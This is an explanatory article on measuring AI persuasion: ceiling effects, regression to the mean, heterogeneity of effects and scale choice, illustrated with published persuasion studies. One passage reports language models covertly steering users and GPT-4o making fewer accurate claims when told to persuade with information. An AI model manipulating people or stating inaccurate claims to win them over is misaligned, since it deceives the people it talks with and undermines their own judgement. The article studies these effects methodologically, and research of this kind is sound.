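# Heterogeneity, prior strength and ceiling effects in measured AI persuasion

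## What an AI persuasion experiment measures

An AI persuasion experiment is a randomised study of whether talking to a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in reply to text, changes what people believe. Researchers instruct the model to argue for one side of a question, let members of the public chat with it for a few minutes, and then compare their opinions with those of people who didn't. Political scientists have long used similar designs to study advertisements and doorstep canvassing. The worry with language models is that they could change opinion on a large scale, and that they might do so by manipulating people instead of informing them.

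Most of these studies report the average change in opinion as their main result. Readers conclude a lot from small differences in this average, so it matters exactly how researchers arrive at it. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies and found no overall difference between models and human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later found that newer models moved people 4.6 points further on a scale from 0 to 100 than elite competitive debaters did.

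### One experiment, step by step

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with adults in the UK. The preprint lists 76,977 participants, as does Hackenburg and Margetts's (2025) press release on the study's publication in *Science*, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. A summary of the published article, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357. The larger figure probably counts some people more than once.

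Each participant passed a short writing test, answered some demographic questions and received one political issue at random. They then gave a belief rating, which is their agreement with a stance on that issue, measured with three items on a scale from 0 to 100. This first rating stands in for the person's prior, meaning what they believe before the conversation. It captures the prior only partly, because someone who has held a view for thirty years can give the same rating of 70 as someone who holds it loosely.

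Participants were then randomly assigned either to talk to a model instructed to persuade them of the stance or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Those in the first group were also randomly assigned a model and one of eight approaches for it to use, such as telling stories or piling up facts. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, all participants answered the same three items again.

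The belief shift is the second rating minus the first, so someone who goes from 35 to 50 has a shift of +15. If the model argued against the claim, researchers can flip the sign so that a positive number always means movement toward the model's side. The result is the direction-aligned shift.

The average treatment effect is the mean outcome of the people who got the persuasive conversation minus the mean outcome of the people who got the comparison condition. Hackenburg and colleagues computed it from the second ratings and adjusted for the first ratings, which removes initial differences between people and makes the estimate more precise. The effect averaged 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the stance.

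Other teams use the same design with variations. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes an experiment in which people answered the same three policy questions before and after the persuasion attempt. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, the control group also chatted with a model, but about a neutral, non-political topic, so that the groups differed in the persuasion and not in the experience of chatting. Scales vary more than designs do. Of the twelve comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, nine used a five-point scale, two a 101-point scale, and one recorded only whether people complied, so the raw averages are not directly comparable.

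Participants usually give the second rating minutes after the conversation ends, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. When the Levers team re-surveyed participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) remained. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed participants after five to ten months and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

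A belief rating also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. A second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, also found no significant correlation (r = 0.18, p = 0.68). In that experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour.

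### Why a belief shift is not an effect

Without a control group, the average belief shift can't be treated as the effect of the conversation, because ratings also change for other reasons. People place a slider imprecisely, or think harder about the question the second time.

One of these other reasons, regression to the mean, moves ratings in a predictable direction. People who give extreme first ratings tend to give less extreme second ones, because part of the first rating was chance. Suppose someone who would usually answer 80 happens to answer 90 the first time. Their next answer will probably be closer to 80, with or without a conversation. If the model was arguing against the claim, this drop looks just like persuasion.

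The limits of the rating scale also distort measured persuasion. On a scale that stops at 100, a person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument. This distortion is called a ceiling effect at the top of the scale and a floor effect at the bottom.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher, so their ratings would be expected to drift down even without persuasion. The second study used a control group to measure that drift. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed the theory with a model that argued against it, and by 1.4 points among people who chatted with a model about something unrelated. The effect is therefore about 13 points, and regression to the mean can explain very little of the fall. The first study had no such control group, so its 10.9-point drop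 was a raw shift, but the second study showed that a drop of that kind was mostly a real effect.

A study with a control group can still mislead if researchers never compare that group directly with the treated group. Researchers often test each group against its own baseline instead, and conclude that the treatment worked if only the treated group changed significantly. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, simulated trials with two groups of 30 in which both groups improved by the same amount, so the treatments did not differ. In 37% of 10,000 runs, only one group showed a significant change. With a slightly smaller common improvement, the figure was 50%. Comparing the two groups directly, with adjustment for the baseline measurement, gave a false positive in about 5% of runs, the expected rate.

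### Why nobody can observe an individual effect

*Y*(1) is the rating a person would give after the persuasive conversation, and *Y*(0) is the rating the same person would give at the same moment without it. The effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Each person either has the conversation or does not, so we can observe only one of the two ratings. Someone might start at 40, talk to the model and end at 55. Without the conversation, they might have answered 40 again, making the effect 15 points. They might also have answered 50 after a second look at the question, making the effect 5, or 58, making it −3. Their belief shift is +15 in all three cases.

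Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Putting the same person through both conditions does not solve it because, as Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) point out in *Causal quartets*, the order of the conditions then affects the answers. In a persuasion study, this happens because a person who has heard the arguments cannot go back to not having heard them.

Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect even though they cannot observe the effect on any one person. The control group shows what the treated people would have answered on average without treatment, so the difference between the group means estimates the mean of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). The same method works within any subgroup that researchers can define before the conversation. *Causal Inference* (2025) calls the average effect within such a subgroup a conditional average treatment effect.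 The 15.2-point effect among people who initially disagreed is an example.

Comparing the treated and control groups does not reveal how many people the conversation pushed the wrong way. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that data on a yes-or-no outcome can in general only give a range for that share, however many people take part. Suppose 40% of the control group ends up agreeing with a claim and 48% of the treated group does. The conversation may have won over 8% of people and turned nobody away. It may also have turned away the 40% who would otherwise have agreed and won over another 48% who would not have. Both possibilities fit the data, so the share turned away could be anything from 0% to 40%. Knowing more about the participants beforehand can narrow the range, but rarely to a single number.

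### Persuasion and manipulation

Hölbling and colleagues define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence other people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. Manipulation is narrower, roughly influence that gets around a person's judgement, for example by concealing its purpose or playing on fear. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studies one form of it, the covert steering of people who came to a chatbot for everyday advice. The size of a belief shift does not show whether the influence was manipulative. In the first conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 11.6 points when the model was told only to inform, and by just 3.8 when it had to persuade without facts or reasoning, so most of a large shift there came from evidence. Yet in the Levers study, where concentrating on information was the most persuasive approach overall, the share of accurate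 claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to do this. A later section discusses where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation.

### Three groups with the same average

Heterogeneity means real differences in how the same treatment affects people. To see why it matters, suppose we knew the true effect on every person in three groups of 100, which no real experimenter can know. Positive numbers mean movement toward the model's side.

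| Group | What happens | Sum of movements | Average | People who move 20 points or more toward the model's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 move 8 points | 800 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 20 move 40 points, 80 do not move | 800 | 8 | 20 |
| C | 60 move 20 points, 40 move back 10 | 1,200 − 400 = 800 | 8 | 60 |

Everyone in group A moved 8 points, and nobody changed their mind dramatically. Someone who started at 30 is now at 38 and still disagrees. A person worried about manipulation would have little reason to fear for any one participant, but would worry about the total effect, because an 8-point shift in everyone could tip a close vote.

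Group B should alarm researchers most, at least until they know more about the twenty people whose views changed. Those twenty moved 40 points, five times the average and enough to take someone from 30 to 70, onto the other side of the question. The other eighty did not move. The twenty may have known little about the issue and met good evidence for the first time, in which case a large change is a good result. They may also be lonely or unusually trusting of software, and the model may have persuaded them because of that. The average is 8 points in either case, and it would be a bad forecast for anyone in the group, since no one moved 8 points.

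Everyone in group C moved, by an average of 16 points ignoring direction. The conversation moved sixty people in the intended direction and forty in the opposite direction, so the group ended up more divided than the net average suggests. The forty may have noticed the pressure and resisted it, which is somewhat reassuring. But anyone who could identify the sixty in advance and talk only to them would get an average effect of 20 points with the same model and script.

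Gelman and colleagues graph similar patterns, all with the same average effect, and add a medical example. If a drug raises survival from 30% to 55%, the simplest reading is that it saved a quarter of the patients and did nothing for the others, not that it made each patient 25 points better off. They therefore argue that an average effect depends on the mix of people in the study. The 9.4 points in the Levers study would also have been different with a different share of people who disagreed at the start.

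Real data are messier than the table. The belief shifts an experimenter observes mix the true effect with noise and the limits of the scale, so shifts that look like group C's could come from group A using the slider carelessly. Telling such cases apart depends on a series of choices, which the following sections cover in the order an experimenter meets them. The first is the rating scale, whose ends limit how far anyone can move. Next are the comparison group, which is needed to separate persuasion from regression to the mean, and the measure of the prior, which must capture how firmly people hold a belief as well as where it falls on the scale. After collecting the ratings, the researcher must choose a score to summarise them, estimate how much people really differ in their response, and look for characteristics that go with larger effects. The researcher can then ask whose beliefs a definition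 of manipulation should model.

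## How the ends of the rating scale distort belief shifts

Suppose a conversation strengthens everyone's agreement with a claim by 15 points. Someone who starts at 50 ends at 65, and someone who starts at 80 ends at 95. Someone who starts at 95 would end at 110, but the scale stops at 100, so the recorded shift is only 5. A researcher who sorts participants by their first rating will find that the strongest believers seem to have moved a third as far as the others, and may wrongly conclude that they resisted the argument, when they were just as persuadable as everyone else.

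The example assumes that an opinion can keep strengthening after the person's answer has reached 100. Statisticians call such an answer censored, meaning it gives only a lower limit for the underlying opinion. People with underlying opinions of 110 and 140 would both answer 100.

Chance variation in people's answers spreads the distortion inwards from the end of the scale. Suppose each answer varies around the person's underlying opinion with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people answer 100 whenever they would otherwise pass it. The same push of 15 then gives these average ratings, to the nearest point:

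| Underlying opinion before the push | Average rating without the conversation | Average rating after it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| 80 | 80 | 93 | 13 |
| 95 | 93 | 99 | 6 |

People who start at 80 now seem slightly resistant too. Their average second answer stays well below 100, but some individual answers reach 100, and the scale can't record the rest of their shift.

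On a 0 to 100 scale, a person who starts at 95 can move only 5 points if the model argues for the claim, but 95 points if it argues against it. Direction-aligned shifts do not correct for this, so a comparison between people who already agree with the model's position and people who disagree with it is also a comparison between people with different amounts of room to move. This may partly explain why the Levers study found a larger effect among people who initially disagreed than in the whole sample, though only the distribution of starting ratings could show how much it contributed.

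### Voting likelihood in the 2024 US election

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, contains an unusually clear case of this distortion. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The model encouraged people to vote if they already preferred its candidate and discouraged them if they preferred the other one. In the paper's peer review file, the referees Nai and Vargiu (2025) pointed out that this gave the model a different task with each audience. The experiment had no neutral control group, so each effect below is a difference between the two randomly assigned groups, or arms.

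Trump supporters' likelihood of voting was 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump model than after talking to the pro-Harris one. Their median starting likelihood was 100, so at least half could not go any higher. Lin and colleagues therefore split them by starting likelihood. The effect was 4.0 points among those who started below 100 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.9) and 0.8 among those who started at 100 (0.1 to 1.5). Harris supporters showed the same pattern. The pro-Harris model's advantage was 2.1 points overall, 5.2 among those who started below 100 (2.3 to 8.0) and 0.5 among those who started at 100 (0.1 to 1.0).

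The researchers made this split after seeing the data, which weakens it as evidence. In their planned analysis, the effect also shrank as starting likelihood rose. That trend was significant among Trump supporters (p = 0.025) but not among Harris supporters (p = 0.095). The overall effects of about 2 points therefore depend heavily on how many people had already decided to vote. The same conversations would probably have produced a larger average effect among less determined voters.

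Whether the ceiling hid any persuasion depends on what the rating measures. If it measures the probability of voting, then 100 is a real limit, because nobody can be more than certain to vote. The small effect at 100 is then accurate, and a campaign would gain few votes by talking to people who give that answer. If the rating measures motivation, people who answer 100 can still become more motivated, but the scale can't record the increase.

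### Why people who start at 100 tend to fall

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. For these they reported, by starting point, how supporters of the model's candidate changed from the first rating to the second:

| Supporters of | Change among those who started below the median | Change among those who started at the median or above |
|---|---|---|
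| Mark Carney (Canada) | +5.4 | −1.2 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | +5.6 | −0.9 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | +8.3 | −0.2 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | +2.4 | −0.6 |

The median likelihood of voting was 99 for Poilievre's supporters and 100 for the other three groups. In every group, people at the top of the scale became slightly less likely to vote after a model urged them to. Only the fall among Carney's supporters was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

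Someone who has answered 100 can only repeat that answer or give a lower one, so any chance variation in the second answer pulls the average down. These falls are therefore not evidence of a backlash. Lin and colleagues offer this effect, regression to the mean, as the likely explanation for the Polish falls, and the next section derives it.

Comparing two randomised arms removes the fall. Suppose that people who start at 100 would average 98.5 when asked again, even without any persuasion. An encouraging model brings their average to 99.0 and a discouraging one brings it to 98.2. Measured from the starting point, the encouraged group has dropped by 1 point, so the encouragement appears to have lowered their belief. But both arms contain the same drift of −1.5, so subtracting the discouraged average from the encouraged one cancels the drift and leaves a difference of +0.8, which has the correct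 sign.

The American figure of 0.8 for Trump supporters at 100 must have arisen in a similar way. None of them could rise, so the pro-Trump arm came out ahead only by falling less than the pro-Harris arm. Without a third arm that had a neutral conversation, we can't tell whether the pro-Trump model kept people at 100 or the pro-Harris model moved them off it. Comparing arms removes the drift, but the ceiling still limits the effect because people at 100 have no room to rise.

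The same caution applies to the rises in the table, because some people who started below the median had given an unusually low first answer by chance. If 40% of Carney's supporters had started below 100, the two changes in the table would average to a rise of about 1.4 points. In the standard version of the conversation, the arms differed by only 0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.7). Some of the rise probably also occurred among people whom the other model was discouraging from voting, though the interval is too wide to be sure.

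The other comparisons between arms were mixed. In the standard version, the model raised voting likelihood by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters. The effect was 3.6 to 6.0 points smaller in three variants, including one without facts and one without personalisation, so little or none of it remained. The standard version had no significant effect on Poilievre's supporters (1.6 points) or Nawrocki's (−2.0).

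### Views that harden out of sight

A ceiling can also hide it when already extreme views grow stronger. Some theories of motivated reasoning predict that people who read arguments against a cherished view will hold it more firmly afterwards, which is called attitude polarisation. Political scientists tested this in five experiments published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024. They asked participants to write about an issue they cared deeply about, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, wrote arguments tailored to each person's position.

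In the first experiment, 89% of participants chose the top of a seven-point scale of attitude strength before they had read any arguments. If the other 11% had all chosen 6, the average could have risen by at most 0.11 points, even if the arguments had strengthened everyone's view. Similar shares chose the top in three of the other experiments. The researchers acknowledged that ceiling effects had limited their ability to detect polarisation in the first three experiments.

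The same pile-up can hide a weakening. If a person's underlying attitude lies far beyond the point at which people answer 7, an argument can weaken it considerably without changing the answer. The second experiment included both core issues and issues that participants cared less about. Among people told to focus on accuracy, a mixture of supporting and opposing arguments lowered attitude strength on the less important issues by 0.38 points, compared with supporting arguments alone. On core issues, the researchers found no significant shift. The ratings don't show whether people defended the views they cared about most or whether those views weakened but were still strong enough to rate a 7.

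### What a slider from 0 to 100 does and does not fix

A slider from 0 to 100 only partly avoids ceiling effects, though some papers on AI persuasion claim that it avoids them. On a five-point scale spread over the same range, an answer of 4 covers about 63 to 87, so someone who moves from 65 to 80 records no change. Someone at 90 is already in the top category, but on a slider they would still have 10 points of room. Finer steps therefore reduce rounding and should move some people off the maximum.

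The slider still has a ceiling problem, however, because often more than half of the answers are 100. Lin and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, and the median answer was 100. In the core-issue experiments, participants also rated their certainty from 0 to 100, and in the four where they did so beforehand, between 64% and 70% chose 100. The same researchers later gave both kinds of scale to 338 people, and 82% gave the maximum on the seven-point strength scale, compared with 55% on the certainty scale. The questions also differed, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

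### Points or odds

Even when nobody is at the end of the scale, whether two groups respond differently can depend on the unit used to measure belief. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Suppose a conversation multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5. A person at 50% moves to 60%, a person at 90% to 93.1% and a person at 95% to 96.6%. The first person moved about six times as far as the third in percentage points, but all three moved by the same 0.41 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians call a difference in effect between groups an interaction, and this one appears only when belief is measured in points.

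The ranking of two groups can reverse when shifts are measured in log-odds instead of points. A move from 50 to 58 is larger in points than a move from 90 to 95, but it multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while the move from 90 to 95 multiplies them by about 2.1. The people who started at 90 therefore moved further in log-odds.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that when the chance of a correct answer drops faster in one condition of a memory experiment than in another, people in that condition may not be forgetting faster. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer, and applied them to the same made-up results. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and slower under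 the fourth. Under all four curves, the same condition gave better memory overall.

An interaction is removable if stretching the scale, while keeping all values in order, can make it disappear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) explains that two influences whose effects only add up can look like such an interaction when the measure is not proportional to what it measures. Ceilings and floors are an extreme case, in which a whole range of opinions gets the same number. Wagenmakers and colleagues also surveyed textbooks, articles, students and faculty, and found that experimental psychologists were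 generally unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus's article.

Some interactions remain however the scale is stretched. If a conversation raises average agreement among sceptics and lowers it among believers, no rescaling of those averages can turn the fall into a rise. Nor can rescaling remove the interaction if one group starts below another and ends above it. But if both groups rise and keep their order, some rescaling can make their rises equal. A finding that a model persuaded one group and repelled another therefore depends much less on the choice of scale than a finding that it persuaded one group more.

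Even the more robust finding can be wrong, because researchers usually average individual answers, and rescaling each answer before averaging can change which average is higher. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give an example from happiness research. Surveys suggest that American women's happiness has declined relative to men's since the 1970s, but the decline can disappear if one assumes that underlying happiness has a longer tail on the unhappy side.

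Whether to measure an effect in percentage points or log-odds depends on the decision it will inform. Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company whose mentoring programme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The effect is much larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote staff in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible now should mentor on-site staff. If it expects their unusually high resignation rate to pass, the effect on the underlying wish to leave may be a better guide, which would favour mentoring remote staff.

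Measuring shifts in points is defensible when the total change matters. If people's stated voting likelihoods are accurate, an average rise of 4 points among 100 people means about four extra votes, wherever on the scale those people started. Log-odds make sense when the rating is a probability that a claim is true and the aim is to measure how much weight people gave the evidence. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, evidence of a given strength multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Someone who moves from 90 to 93.1 may therefore have given the evidence as much weight as someone who moves from 50 to 60. This reasoning doesn't easily apply to ratings of support for a policy, because a rating of 90 out of 100 for higher taxes isn't a probability.

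Log-odds also don't work at the ends of the scale, since the odds at 100 are infinite. A researcher has to replace 100 with a slightly lower number. For someone who falls from 100 to 98, the shift in log-odds is −0.7 if the replacement is 99, −1.4 if it is 99.5 and −3.0 if it is 99.9. With data like the US voting likelihoods, where at least half the answers are 100, this arbitrary choice could determine the result.

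Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results in every unit that researchers could justify. Near the middle of the scale, points and log-odds usually show the same group moving more. Where they don't, researchers should report that the answer depends on the unit.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to choose claims on which most people start well away from the ends. However, the results then describe persuasion on questions where people are undecided, and may not apply to the firm convictions that worry people most. Nai and Vargiu suggested that Lin and colleagues rerun their analysis without people who already favoured the model's candidate as strongly as the scale allowed. They added that this would not eliminate ceiling effects, since someone at 98 would stay in with only 2 points of room. Researchers who exclude people in this way must use the first rating, because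 the conversation has already influenced the second, and must apply the same rule in both arms. They can also have the model argue only against strong views, as in Lin and colleagues' ballot-measure experiment. This gives everyone room to move, but cannot show whether a model that agreed with people would have strengthened their views.

A scale that combines several questions can distinguish between people who all give the top answer to a single question. In the second core-issue experiment, 85% of participants gave the maximum answer to the single question about attitude strength, but only 45% did so on a set of questions about certainty. The researchers developed harder questions for the last two experiments. One set asked what people would sacrifice for their position, such as a friendship or their freedom, and fewer than 1% of the control group had the maximum score. Another asked how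 confidently people could defend their position in settings such as a live interview, and about 13% of the control group had the maximum score.

Such scales take longer to answer and need testing beforehand. They may also measure something other than belief, since a person can be completely sure that a policy is right and still be unwilling to go to jail for it. In the researchers' own test, willingness to make sacrifices correlated at only 0.18 with the ordinary seven-point question, although the pile-up of answers on that question would lower any correlation.

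Statistical models can allow for the ceiling after the fact. The best known is the Tobit model, which assumes an underlying opinion *y*\* that follows an ordinary regression:

*y*\* = *a* + *b* × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + *c* × (first rating) + random error

The recorded rating equals the underlying opinion, *y*\*, if that is below 100, and is 100 otherwise. The fitting software treats a rating of 83 as an exact value of *y*\*, but a rating of 100 only as evidence that *y*\* was at least 100. The coefficient *b* estimates the shift in the underlying opinion. For a small shift, the average recorded rating changes by roughly *b* times the share of people below the ceiling, so if half the sample is at 100, a shift of 5 points raises the average by about 2.5.

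Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, tested this approach on simulated data with a floor, where the same logic applies. They built 10,000 datasets for each set of conditions, each with 250 to 1,000 people and no true interaction. Ordinary linear regression often detected an interaction anyway. Larger samples made this worse, because they narrowed the confidence interval around a biased estimate without reducing the bias. The Tobit model gave false positives at the expected rate at every sample size. For a scale with only a few answer options, Rohrer and Arslan show that ordinal regression, which treats the answers as ordered categories, can also remove a false interaction.

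These results hold when the model's assumptions are true, as they were by construction in the simulations. The Tobit model assumes that opinions continue past 100 and that errors are normally distributed with the same spread for everyone. When half the answers are 100, the estimate relies heavily on the assumed shape of the unobserved tail. The model above also treats the first rating as exact, although an initial 100 is just as censored as a final one. Using the belief shift as the outcome complicates the model further, because each person's upper limit is then 100 minus their first rating.

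Researchers should always publish a histogram of the first ratings and the share of people at 0 and at 100 in each arm, before and after the conversation. This takes very little effort, though it reveals the problem without correcting it. Domingue and colleagues note that many papers omit this information. When it is missing, readers can make a rough check from the mean and standard deviation. Domingue and colleagues did this for a study of depressive symptoms and estimated that nearly 10% of scores were at the floor. If a paper reports an average first rating of 85 with a standard deviation of 25, the top of the scale is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve with those values would put about 27% of people above 100, so a large group of participants probably started at or very near the ceiling.

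## Separating persuasion from regression to the mean

Regression to the mean probably explains the falls from 100 in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, but it also affects ratings far from the ends of the scale, so leaving people room to move solves only part of the problem with belief shifts. Francis Galton discovered this pattern over a century ago. As *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes, he found that tall parents had, on average, children shorter than themselves, and short parents had taller ones.

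How much regression to the mean biases a persuasion experiment depends on how researchers choose which side the model argues for. If they have the model argue against each person's first rating, regression to the mean looks like persuasion.

### Deriving the expected second rating

We can split each rating into a stable value, which is the same both times, and noise, which is new each time and averages zero:

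first rating = stable value + first noise

second rating = stable value + second noise

Noise in the ratings includes careless use of the slider, passing moods and different readings of the question. Reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences in people's stable values. If *r* is 0.8, the other 20% of the variation is noise.

Someone whose first rating, *x*, is far above the average, *m*, probably has a fairly high stable value and also some upward noise. Only the stable part carries over to the second rating. If stable values and noise are both normally distributed, the carried-over part is on average the fraction *r* of the distance from the mean:

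expected second rating = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

With *m* = 50 and *r* = 0.8, a person who first says 90 is 40 points above the mean. On average, 32 of those points are stable and 8 are chance, so we expect a second rating of 82 even without persuasion.

| First rating | Expected second rating | Belief shift | Direction-aligned shift if the model argues against the starting side |
|---|---|---|---|
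| 10 | 18 | +8 | +8 |
| 30 | 34 | +4 | +4 |
| 70 | 66 | −4 | +4 |
| 90 | 82 | −8 | +8 |

The formula assumes that the second ratings are as spread out as the first. If they aren't, the multiplier is the correlation between the two ratings times the ratio of the second standard deviation to the first. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example with heights, where the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviations are 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children. The multiplier is then 0.7, so the children of a parent 2 inches above average are expected to be 1.4 inches above average.

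*Scientific Misunderstanding* objects to treating regression to the mean as something that pulls on individuals, because the expected drift depends on the group we compare a person with. If reliability is 0.8, someone who rates a tax cut at 70 in a sample averaging 50 should drift down to 66. But if we learn that she belongs to a party whose members average 80, with the same reliability, we should expect her to drift up to 72. Both predictions are correct averages for the people they describe. Researchers therefore shouldn't use the formula to correct individual shifts, but they can use it to judge how large the drift could be and then measure the drift with a control group.

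### When the model always argues against the starting side

Having the model argue against each person's starting view gives everyone room to move. Studies of human persuaders use this design too. In *Who is persuasive* (Northwestern University, 2025), more than 3,000 people rated their opinions from 0 to 10, read arguments against those opinions and rated them again. About 30% of the attempts succeeded and about 11% backfired. Regression to the mean would also make moves toward the other side more common than moves away from it, so the gap between those figures is hard to interpret on its own. The researchers could check this because they asked another 500 people for their opinions twice without showing them an argument.

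The last column of the table shows why the design is risky. High starters drift down while the model argues down, and low starters drift up while it argues up, so every expected drift counts in the model's favour. For normally distributed ratings centred on 50, the average drift is

(1 − *r*) × standard deviation × √(2/π)

where √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average distance from the mean in standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 25 and *r* = 0.8, this gives 0.2 × 25 × 0.8, or about 4 points of apparent persuasion. It would be 2 points with a reliability of 0.9 and 6 with a reliability of 0.7. The assumed mean and spread are realistic: in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the first ratings of 1,500 people averaged between 49 and 51 in each arm, with standard deviations of 25 to 26. The reliability of 0.8 is only an assumption, and it will vary between questions.

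Most of the drift comes from people whose stable values are near 50, although the table makes it look as if people with extreme views cause it. If someone's stable value is 90, the model almost always argues against the claim, and her first rating is too high as often as it is too low, so her drift averages zero. Someone with a stable value of 50 might happen to answer 61. The model then argues against the claim, and he will probably drop back by 11 points. If he had happened to answer 39, the model would have argued for the claim, and he would probably have risen by 11. Chance determines which side the model argues, and his return to 50 counts as persuasion either way. With the numbers above, a person like this contributes about 9 points of false persuasion on average.

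This leads to a more general formula, which holds for any distribution of stable values as long as the noise is normal:

average drift = 2 × variance of the noise × share of people per scale point at the cutoff

In the example, the noise has a variance of 125 (20% of 25²) and about 1.6% of people fall on each point near 50, so the drift is again 4 points. On a polarised question with only 0.4% of people on each point near 50, the drift would be 1 point. A histogram of first ratings therefore shows whether drift is likely to be a large problem in a study with this design.

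### Warnings about AI persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether a short warning makes people harder to persuade. The warning explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model that tried to change their views. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and questions about housing. The second used Grok 4.5 and one of 15 political questions.

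The model argued for the claim if a person's first rating was below 40 and against it if the rating was above 60. For people in between, the researchers randomised the direction. This removes the drift among those people, who would make up 31% of the sample under the normal distribution used above, but it would cut the average drift across the whole sample only from 4.0 to 3.7 points. Chance still affects which side of 40 or 60 a person's first rating falls on, and nearly as many people are close to each of those cutoffs as to a single cutoff at 50.

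Regression to the mean doesn't bias the comparison between people who saw the warning and people who didn't, because the researchers assigned the warning at random and the effect is equal in both groups. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points (−0.0 to 6.5), and a version that also revealed the model's side reduced it by 3.5 (0.1 to 6.9). The pooled reduction across both experiments was 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4). Orchinik and Rand note that these comparisons, unlike the raw shifts, are clean causal estimates.

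Their headline result, however, is a percentage, which is harder to interpret. They report that warnings reduced belief change by 48.1%, which they calculated by dividing each reduction by the raw shift in the unwarned group. That group moved by a pooled average of 8.4 points, but everyone in the study had a persuasive conversation, so we can't tell how much of this shift was drift. If unwarned people move 10 points, of which 4 are drift, and a warning reduces the shift by 3, it has removed 30% of the raw shift but half of the 6 points of persuasion. Drift would therefore make the warning look less effective than it was. The percentage also depends heavily on how one averages, since the pooled reduction of 2.1 points is only about a quarter of the pooled shift.

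The first experiment should have much less drift than the second. In the first, the researchers chose the model's side from one question about denser housing, but measured the shift as the average of that question and four others. If the noise in a person's answers differs from question to question, only the question used to choose the side should drift, and it makes up a fifth of the average. In the second experiment, the same question determined both the model's side and the shift, so the measured shift includes all of its drift.

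Comparing second ratings among people who started between 40 and 60 is also a safe way to measure persuasion. Those who heard arguments for the claim had the same expected drift as those who heard arguments against it, so any difference between the two groups' second ratings came from the conversations.

### An average of zero can hide two drifts

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. When a rating was exactly 5, it chose the direction at random. For the other four acts, participants talked about something neutral, such as whether they preferred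 dogs or cats. They rated each act again after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

The average control rating barely changed, because two opposite drifts largely cancelled out. It was 5.40 before the conversation, 5.40 after it and 5.37 two weeks later. When Teng and colleagues split the ratings by starting point, those that had started above 5 fell significantly between the second and third measurements (p = 0.005), while those that had started below 5 rose slightly.

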